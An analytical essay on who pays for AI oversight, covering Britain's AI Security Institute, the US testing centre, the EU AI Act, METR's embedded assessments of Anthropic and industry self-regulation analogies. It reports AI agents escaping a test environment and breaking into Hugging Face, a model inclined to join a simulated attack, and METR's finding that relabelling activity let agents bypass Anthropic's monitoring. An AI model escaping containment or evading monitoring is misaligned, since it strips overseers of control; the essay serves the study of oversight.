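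Britain may still get more out of Inspect than other countries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect British testing companies to benefit from a supply of people trained on the software and from working with its developers. They say the think tanks and companies around the institute have created 12,500 jobs and add more than £1 billion a year to the economy. These benefits to Britain may help explain why a medium-sized country pays so much for tests that protect everyone.

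The institute's weakness is that it relies on developers to share their models voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that forcing them to share would require legislation. More money would let the institute test more thoroughly, but would not give it access to a model that a developer had decided to withhold.

The institute's advice can reach the public quickly when the government wants it to. On 29 November its directors wrote to Burnham about the growing risks, and the next day he had them publish the letter as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Woollacott reports the institute's finding that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months, but by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then were improving even faster. Task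 length grows almost threefold in a year at the earlier rate and more than fivefold at the February rate, so a test that was hard enough in January may be far too easy by December.

Burnham responded by offering the institute's expertise to other countries and promising to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies. A government counting only domestic benefits would not go this far. But most leading developers are foreign, so Britain cannot protect its own people without cooperation from abroad. The offer may also bring it influence.

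### The American centre

Most of the leading developers are American, but the US government spends much less on its testing centre than Britain spends on its institute. The US centre, part of the Commerce Department, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The British budget is therefore about $80 million a year, so the promised £120 million equals roughly two more years of funding.

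The exploitation hypothesis would predict the opposite. The comparison is incomplete because other American agencies also work on AI security and their spending is harder to see. Still, Congress funds the centre specifically for this purpose, and its supporters think it has too little money. Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though a later Congress would still have to decide whether to spend it. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also proposed removing a cap on how many technical experts it could hire, and withdrew that too. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in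 June.

The centre's name has changed with its political leadership. The Biden administration called it the AI Safety Institute. Under Trump it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. Obernolte's bill would have called it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

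The centre's leadership has been equally unsettled. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of the centre's parent institute has also been the centre's acting director. That year the centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

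Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right, since a president who pays more for tests may also expect to influence the findings. Outsiders cannot check for such interference while the centre publishes nothing.

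The centre's access to models is voluntary too. In May 2026 it made testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reports that Meta had still not joined a month later. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' ability to hack, a few weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

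The August review covers only closed models, which stay under their developers' control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). It leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. This is a serious gap because a developer can fix or withdraw a closed model after a problem appears but cannot recall copies of an open one.

Companies may also be under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites CNBC's sources, who said in July that the White House was deciding which organisations could have early access to certain Anthropic and OpenAI models. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. A government with few formal powers over AI can still influence companies that depend on its goodwill.

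### Legal power in Europe

By contrast, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission enforcement powers over the developers of general-purpose AI models. Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million for refusing to cooperate. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

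The British institute depends on developers being willing to share their models, which might make it reluctant to embarrass them. The AI Office has the legal power to demand access, so it has less to lose by antagonizing them. But the Act applies to models that companies put on the European market. If a developer keeps a model off that market, by choice or because its own government tells it to, the threat of a fine may not get the Office access to it. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets, so the public may not learn everything the Office finds.

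A right to test a model also does not provide the people and methods to do it well. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined three published exercises in which national institutes tested AI systems together, and classed the AI Office as a body that ran tests others had designed. This describes only the Office's part in those exercises, but it suggests that Britain, which has no power to compel access, has had more influence over how governments test AI than the AI Office, which can impose large fines.

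### The request to test American models first

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's institute until the US government had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, according to Stan's account of the report. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and gave the reason "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

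Anthropic appeared to have complied already. It had released its Mythos 5.1 model only to some American organisations, and said it was working with the government to give access to more domestic and international partners. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the institute.

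On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about this, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The restriction ended 17 days after Politico made it public. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take its early access for granted.

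The episode complicates the idea that nobody can limit who gets the protection a safety test provides. Suppose a tester discovers that a new model can break into a common type of hospital database. If the developer then trains the model to refuse such requests, hospitals everywhere are safer. But the tester's government could also use the finding to fix the databases in its own country's hospitals before the model comes out. Only that country gets this second benefit as long as its government keeps the finding to itself. Economists use the term "club good" for something that many can share but its owner can deny to outsiders.

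Withholding information wastes money when two governments need the same information. Suppose each gets half of the benefit in the square-root example. If one pays 25 for tests and shares the results, each gets a benefit of 50, and their combined net benefit is 75. If neither shares, each pays 25 for its benefit of 50, and their combined net benefit is only 50 because the second government pays to repeat the first one's tests.

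The ability to withhold a good could be an advantage, because a government can use it to make others pay. If the two governments each put 50 into a joint programme, each would receive 100 and come out 50 ahead. Neither could free-ride because, as in a club with membership fees, a government that didn't pay would receive nothing.

But the US government did not ask Britain for money in its request, and Britain was hardly a free rider, since its institute had about eight times the budget of the American centre. If the British tests led developers to fix their models, Americans benefited from work that Britain paid for. By delaying the tests, the US government risked losing some of that free protection in return for a head start in securing its own systems.

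Britain could pass a law requiring companies to submit models for testing before selling them there. This would give it some of the EU's leverage, but the US government could still keep models from British testers, as it could from the EU's. Bloomberg reported that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A company under such an order would probably delay its British launch rather than defy its own government.

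### How much goes to security

In the British AI package of October 2026, four security programmes receive £415 million of the £621 million in individually listed items, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The figures for biosecurity, the institute and the Sovereign AI Fund come from Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*.

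| Item | Amount | Share of listed total |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | £165 million | 27% |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | 19% |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | 11% |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | 10% |
| Everything else, including £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund | £206 million | 33% |

The biosecurity money includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, and company commitments could bring the laboratory's total funding to £300 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

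HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the package aims to spread the opportunities of AI, help British AI companies grow and protect the country from threats. These aims don't include measuring AI's effects on jobs or public services. Some of the remaining £206 million might still support such work, and other parts of government collect employment data, but no measurement programme stands out as comparable in scale to the security programmes.

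Even most of the security money does not pay for oversight of AI. The institute examines AI systems, but the other three programmes, which account for £295 million of the £415 million (71%), mainly strengthen the country's defences against attacks and diseases. A government that counts only domestic benefits has good reason to divide its money this way, because defences for British hospitals protect mostly British patients, while a test that makes a model safer also protects foreigners. American border controls against Ebola had the same appeal of mainly protecting people at home.

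Governments probably spend so little on tracking AI's effect on jobs because the effect is gradual. A cyberattack happens on a particular day and ministers have to answer for it, whereas a slow fall in hiring may go unnoticed until another party is in power. A government that wants companies to adopt AI might also find the results inconvenient, which would give it less reason to pay for the research. Benefits to other countries don't explain the low spending, since a survey of how AI is changing hiring in Britain would mainly benefit Britain.

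American politics offers some evidence for both explanations. The August testing framework dealt with hacking. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan have drafted a broader law that includes provisions for monitoring AI's effects on the workforce, but it was still a draft in June. At the committee meeting on Obernolte's bill, Representative Luz Rivas said the majority had threatened to drop a different bill, on measuring data centres' energy and water use, if she proposed studying the effects on nearby communities. The chairman replied that he encouraged robust debate. The committee approved the data centre bill without her amendment, so it agreed to measure resource use but never voted on whether to study the effects on communities.

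### The case for secrecy and a security focus

A state has good reasons to spend heavily on security. Only a state can lawfully combine intelligence reports, classified knowledge of pathogens and access to government networks. A university can study hiring if companies share their data, but it cannot test whether a model would help someone break into a defence ministry. If others can pay to study AI's effects on jobs and only the state can assess its use in weapons, it makes sense for the state to start with weapons. AI's hacking ability is also improving quickly, and a late warning of an attack may be useless, whereas a late survey of hiring still has some value.

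Putting security first in AI oversight works only if somebody also studies AI's effects on jobs, and a university may be unable to get the data without help from a government that can require companies to report it. National statistical offices count how many people have jobs, but their usual surveys don't record whether an employer stopped hiring because of AI. Adding a question about this would cost little compared with building a laboratory. Governments therefore have a much better case for putting security first than for leaving out slow effects such as those on jobs.

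There are also good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how a model broke into widely used software would show criminals how to do the same until somebody fixed the software, and even allies may leak it. Companies may also refuse to share a model if they expect the tester to reveal how it works. The American official made a similar argument for going first, that a government that receives a powerful hacking tool should have a chance to secure its own systems before more people get the tool.

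But these arguments only justify keeping certain details secret for a certain time. The centre could still say which models it tested and whether they passed. The Associated Press compares AI with cars, which American regulators crash into walls before analysing the data and publishing it. Carmakers can see in advance the standards they will have to meet, and buyers can compare cars. An AI tester could publish its methods and overall results at once, and add the details of a vulnerability after it is fixed. That would also protect the tester, since the White House would find it harder to change a result if the method and publication deadline were already public.

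The argument for secrecy is even weaker when it excludes another government's testers. Britain's institute already handles unreleased models from the same companies, and an extra team might find a danger that the Americans missed. The American centre has only $10 million a year and could use the help.

### Countries without their own testers

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have institutes similar to Britain's. Most countries have none and rely on tests that others pay for. In Olson's terms these countries are free riders, though for many of them just setting up an institute would cost more than they could gain from it.

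Adan and colleagues studied what happens when such countries do take part. They searched more than 200 sources for African projects to evaluate AI between 2022 and 2025 and found 12 that met their criteria. For each, they asked who decided what to test and how (design authority) and who controlled the computers, data, money and access to models (infrastructure authority). African researchers often supplied data, languages and tasks while institutions elsewhere controlled the rest. When African researchers controlled the design but not the infrastructure, they had at most partial independence.

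Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, its researchers wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated and labelled test data in Kiswahili, and helped with the cybersecurity analysis. Kenya had only labelled data in earlier exercises, so its role had grown. Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and the published record doesn't show Kenya running any of the models. Adan and colleagues point out that Kenya may still have been able to repeat the tests alone.

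Kenya contributed Kiswahili data and staff time to a shared good, and a richer country could not easily have produced these itself. Counting only money would miss these contributions, so it would be unfair to call Kenya a free rider here. However, Kenya had little control over when anyone would produce the shared good again.

A country can rely on other countries' tests only for dangers they share. A British test of whether a model can help design a virus protects Kenyans too, but a test of fraud in English may not show how well a model can imitate a Nairobi bank in Kiswahili. Nearly all of the benefit of a Kiswahili test goes to East Africa. Britain's stake in it is close to zero, so by the usual rule Britain would spend almost nothing on it. Kenya's stake is large, but Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power.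 This is another case of provider bias, but here the neglected people live in another country.

More access would help African institutes, but some kinds are easier to withdraw than others. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as money that the evaluator controls while it lasts, whereas a technology company can withdraw free computing credits at any time. They argue that evaluators should control priorities, methods and publication, and keep their access long enough to test later models. Burnham's offer to share the British institute's expertise could meet those conditions if Kenyan researchers chose the questions and ran the models themselves. If British staff did both, Kenya would get more tests but would still depend on Britain to continue them and on American permission for Britain to see the models.

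## What frontier developers pay for

Government testers in Britain and the United States can examine only the models that developers agree to show them. A developer can also open its internal records and let outsiders question the people who built its systems. Developers have their own reasons to support oversight, but mostly oversight of accidents and security.

### Why a developer would pay

Accidents are expensive for the company responsible. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that the company temporarily slowed model development and that the incident caused great cost and delays to its research. So even if nobody sues, a developer gains by finding gaps in its monitoring before an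 accident and by investigating quickly after one.

Lawsuits add to that gain. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says an outside audit could give a developer evidence to use in court. But written findings can also help the other side. After a data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. A developer worried about liability may therefore pay for tests that show it took care, but avoid investigating problems it can't fix. It also faces little legal risk from harms that nobody can trace to one company. For example, a graduate who gets no interviews because employers now use AI probably doesn't know whom to sue, though a hacked firm may.

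Attracting customers is another reason for developers to pay for audits. A hospital or bank can't easily check a developer's safety claims, and Brundage and colleagues argue that careless developers can make the same claims as careful ones at lower cost. A credible audit would help careful developers win contracts. But customers mainly want to know whether a model is reliable and their data are secure. They have little reason to pay more for research into declines in hiring, particularly if they bought the model to hire fewer people.

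A serious accident at one developer could also make the public distrust the others. This gives each developer a reason to support safety methods that its rivals will use, and some fund joint work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But a company that gives evaluators access uses staff time and risks embarrassment, while its rivals can read the published lessons without doing the same. Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary assessments could expose well-intentioned companies to legal and reputational risks and shield those that refuse to take part. Fear of a shared scandal also doesn't make companies want comparisons that would show which of them is the least safe.

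Some developers may hope to prevent stricter laws by paying for oversight. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic and other companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Early customs about access and publication can influence what later laws require, so a developer has reason to fund assessments on terms it could accept permanently. It has much less reason to support inspectors who could arrive uninvited. But a company that sincerely wanted scrutiny would also sign the accord, so signing it is little evidence of a company's motive.

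There is little evidence that staff demand oversight, but there is one clear example. In March 2026 an evaluator from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. An Anthropic employee had initiated the project, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Employees who work with the models every day are well placed to notice weaknesses in such systems, but they are less likely to notice how the models affect hiring at other companies.

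### Tests, credits and grants

Of its contributions to oversight, a developer has the most control over its own testing. Developers publish some of their results, often alongside outsiders' findings, in system cards, which describe a new model's behaviour and risks. Internal tests can miss serious problems. Charnock and colleagues describe a case in which Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in a version of its Opus model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic has also reported that it did not at first notice real security incidents that its models caused during testing.

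Developers give outsiders model access and free tokens, the units of text that developers use to measure and charge for a model's use. METR relies on donations for funding but uses tokens from several developers for its evaluations, research and engineering.

Credits of this kind can cost a developer less than their price. Suppose credits that sell for a pound cost 50 pence to supply, and the recipient would not have bought them anyway. In the square-root example, a company with half of the benefit would give 25 in cash. If credits were as useful as cash, it would give credits priced at 100, which would cost it 50. But credits are less useful, because an evaluator can't pay salaries with them and can usually spend them only on the donor's products. A tester with credits from one developer will therefore find it easier to study that developer's models than its rivals'.

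Research grants leave the recipient freer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services support the Alignment Project, a research fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute. The UK government quotes Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, as saying that the hardest problems need independent teams testing different assumptions, and that the grants complement the company's own alignment work. OpenAI's support is a generous contribution to a public good, since rivals can use any published results, but it funds work on a subject the company already needed to study, not research into how obedient AI systems affect a labour market.

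### The British biosecurity lab

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in resources for the AI biosecurity laboratory that Britain announced in October 2026. As described in EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026), the pledges include no cash.

| Contributor | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million | Public funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits |
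| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, model access and technical support |

The lab could therefore spend only £100 million of the £300 million headline total on biologists, equipment or a building. The credits may still be valuable, since the lab's detection work will need a lot of computing. But their value in pounds depends partly on the companies donating them, which set the prices of their own models.

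The Cabinet Office says the lab will be an independent nonprofit. It will have no shareholders, but its nonprofit status doesn't determine who will appoint its board, choose its projects or decide what it publishes. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research will be research partners, and could influence the lab even without seats on its board. Unlike laboratory equipment, which stays when a funder leaves, access to a company's model can be withdrawn. If the lab's scientists have built their detection system around that model, they will then have to rebuild part of it.

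Much of the lab's work will defend the public against disease rather than oversee AI. Developers still benefit, because better detection would limit the damage if someone used a chatbot to help make a pathogen. The same government package gives an AI Economics Institute £23 million over three years to study AI's effects on productivity, employment and living standards. EconoTimes lists company pledges only for biosecurity.

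### How an outside assessment is agreed

Developers usually give outsiders access to private information through individually negotiated contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms. Brundage and colleagues found that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments made under these contracts. Charnock and colleagues describe what a better contract would contain for an embedded assessment, in which evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

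The two sides first agree on when the assessment will happen and what it will examine. If the developer chooses the occasion each time, it can invite evaluators when it expects a good result. The contract could instead set regular dates or name events that require a review, such as a serious incident. It could also allow surprise visits, which are common in food inspection. Charnock and colleagues prefer a permanent presence because developers change their systems often.

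Under the proposal, evaluators would see what the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see, and the company would have to explain any refusal. In return, evaluators might use company laptops, sign confidentiality agreements and let the company check any material before it leaves the building. They might also have to wait before taking a job with a competitor. The contract could protect them from lawsuits over testing that stays within the agreed limits.

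Evaluators then test the company's systems, interview its staff and read its records, checking each source against the others. In the March assessment of Anthropic, METR found a flaw that someone testing the model from outside would have had little chance of noticing. The company's monitoring covered only activity that its software labelled as coming from Claude Code, its programming tool. Changing a single setting altered the label, so an agent's activity could bypass monitoring.

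Before publication, the company reads a draft, corrects factual errors and asks for redactions. Charnock and colleagues would let it remove sensitive information but not findings that merely make it look bad, and the evaluator would decide the final wording. Serious unresolved problems would go to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board, and in extreme cases to a government body. METR's public report on the March assessment describes no such procedure, although Anthropic acted quickly on some of the findings.

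Three assessments from 2026 show how much control developers have kept in practice.

| Assessment | What evaluators could use | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | The companies' most capable internal models and private information about their use | Could redact its information or leave without public notice, but could not veto the report |
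| Behaviour of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack | Records and staff over six days on site, but not the model involved | Could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the review |
| Speed of AI research at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

Researchers on industry funding have little direct evidence of self-censorship, but METR provides some in its account of the four-company assessment. METR says its need for good working relationships influenced the option to leave silently and its reluctance to contest redactions. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. Its candour is reassuring, but its account also shows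 that a developer can influence what an evaluator publishes without paying the evaluator.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic invited METR to examine how much AI was speeding up its research. The company was preparing to go public, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to slow down. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on computing, staffing, benchmark scores and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

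This access was unusual and more than METR had expected, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic could still decline individual requests. METR saw test results for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received permission to try the models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed, also with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

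METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but it hid how close the company might be to doubling its research speed.

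That closeness mattered because the company had set an early warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public report alone did not contain enough information for anyone to make this criticism.

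Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

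Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a detailed account of how it had sped up its research could help rivals do the same, which might intensify the race that Amodei wanted to slow. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial lead, and readers can't tell which purpose any particular one served. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they have to trust METR. They have to trust it more than METR thinks ideal, on a question its own team did not fully agree on.

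About six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, had argued against relying on such trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own views. Publishing it would also let people judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. Her argument applies even to an evaluator that everyone considers honest, because honest experts can misread ambiguous data.

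### Access that a developer can withdraw

The best argument for accepting a developer's terms is that evaluators who refuse them usually learn less. Even a well-funded public body needs the developer's permission for access. Britain's institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to get Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the company announced the model, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Developers also have good reason to limit who sees their security systems, because a careless evaluator could leak information that helps attackers.

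*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in the same research centre as some of them. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor the way Anthropic can end METR's access.

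Gyges is right that METR lacks authority but goes too far in criticising its independence. METR (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR much deeper access in August, and METR criticised the company again in November. An evaluator that had lost its independence would probably not have published either criticism. But METR also agreed in November that the risk of catastrophe was low, and neither review shows what would happen if METR concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to use.

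More money from other sources would not end evaluators' dependence on Anthropic for access. Donors could pay for METR's tokens, but they can't buy Anthropic's internal data unless the company agrees. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which brings in more expertise, but they depend on Anthropic for access too.

Even so, withdrawing access may hurt a developer. Suppose publishing a bad finding would harm a company by 15 units. If leaving quietly would harm it by only 1, it will leave. If the evaluator can announce that the company has left, and the loss of trust would harm it by 20, it will stay and accept the finding. The silent exit in the four-company assessment kept the harm from leaving low, while Amodei's public promise of ongoing access has probably raised it for Anthropic. A finding that would harm the company by 50 could still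 end the arrangement, even though the public most needs to see findings that serious.

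## Industry bodies funded by their largest members

Developers would find it harder to stop working with evaluators if every developer belonged to a self-regulatory body, an organisation that sets or enforces rules for its members and that their industry funds and governs. American nuclear utilities, chemical companies and stockbrokers have all set up such bodies, with very different results.

### Why a large firm would carry small ones

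Members of an industry body pay dues, which may be equal or rise with a firm's size. Large members often pay a larger share of the dues than they receive of the benefit, and the square-root example shows why they might accept this.

Suppose the AI industry gets 40% of society's benefit from oversight, with one large firm holding a stake of 20% and four small firms holding 5% each. If the large firm pays alone, it spends 4 and ends up 4 ahead, and each small firm gets a benefit of 2 for free. Together, the five firms would do best to spend 16. If they split that cost in proportion to their stakes, each small firm would pay 2 for a benefit of 4, a net gain of 2, which is the same as when it paid nothing. Only the large firm would gain from the agreement, so it has a reason to offer the others a discount.

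| Arrangement | Large firm pays | Large firm's net gain | Each small firm pays | Each small firm's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm alone | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Dues in proportion to stake | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Discount for small firms | 10 | 6 | 1.50 | 2.50 |

With the discount, the large firm pays 62.5% of the bill and gets half of the industry's benefit, which still leaves it better off than it would be alone. But a small firm would do even better by leaving. The other four firms would cut their spending to 12.25, and the firm that left would get a benefit of 3.50 without paying. To keep that firm in, the body needs a selective incentive worth more than 1 to it, such as a penalty for leaving.

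Even with all five firms inside, the industry spends only 16 of the 100 that would be best for society.

Large firms also benefit in ways the example leaves out. A large firm may lose less by paying for a careless small firm's inspections than by sharing the blame for its accident. The firm that pays most may also have the most influence over the standards, and can steer them towards practices it already follows.

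### The nuclear industry's inspectors

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators had made a similar mistake, but the lesson never reached Three Mile Island.

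Before the end of 1979 the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), is named for the utilities' position after the accident, in which any one of them could ruin the rest.

INPO's teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years. They watch people work, read records and grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it tells them to the utility's chief executive and has shown them to the industry's other chief executives at a private annual meeting. Rees thought embarrassing chief executives in front of their peers was one of INPO's most effective tools.

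Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, requires INPO membership for cover and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. A utility that stopped paying its INPO dues would therefore risk losing its insurance, which would harm it much more than paying the dues.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down, backs up INPO. At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, peer pressure was not enough until the commission acted. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and the top executives soon left.

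American reactors became more reliable. A typical reactor shut down automatically because of a problem about seven times a year in 1980, and less than once a year by the late 1990s. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because the commission tightened its own rules over the same period and every utility joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. Both organisations also missed serious problems, including a large cavity that acid had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, which workers found in 2002.

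Secrecy probably helps INPO's inspectors, because plant staff can admit mistakes without reading about them in the press. But it also keeps information from the public. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily, so even people living next to a plant could not force it to release them.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to codes on pollution, accident prevention and dealing with local communities. In the programme's early years, the association required no outside inspection and expelled no one for breaking the codes.

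Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed several thousand American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that plants reported to the government. They weighted each plant's releases by toxicity and compared them with what they would expect from a plant of the same size and industry. They then compared plants whose owners had joined Responsible Care with plants whose owners had not.

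The members tended to be dirtier than other firms to begin with, and after the programme started they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that an industry body without explicit sanctions is vulnerable to opportunism, since a firm can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work it requires.

The comparison is complicated because firms chose whether to join. A company that expected trouble cutting its pollution might have been more eager to join for the sake of the programme's good name, in which case the programme would not have caused its slow progress. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which extended the period to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme,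 while pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year.

But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every hundred plants, a 69% reduction.

The difference looks like provider bias. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and frightens people who live near any of the industry's plants, whereas routine pollution harms people who may never learn its source. The two papers do not prove this explanation, but the pattern is consistent with firms putting their effort where they had the most at stake. An AI industry body might likewise reduce accidents but do nothing about the use of AI in hiring.

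A 1986 law had forced plants, including those outside the programme, to disclose their toxic releases, which gave researchers data to measure the voluntary codes against. Nobody could have reached these findings from the industry's own reports. The association later required its members to get outside certification.

### The brokers' regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms on an annual budget of over a billion dollars. Firms pay it fees based on their revenue, number of registered staff and trading volume, so large firms provide much of the money.

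FINRA reserves some board seats for small, mid-sized and large firms, and governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it. A large firm therefore doesn't gain control of the board by paying more.

Federal law requires brokers that do business with the public to join FINRA. FINRA can demand records and testimony, and it can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm through a fast-track procedure before the commission had reviewed the case, which shows how much FINRA's strongest penalty depends on the commission.

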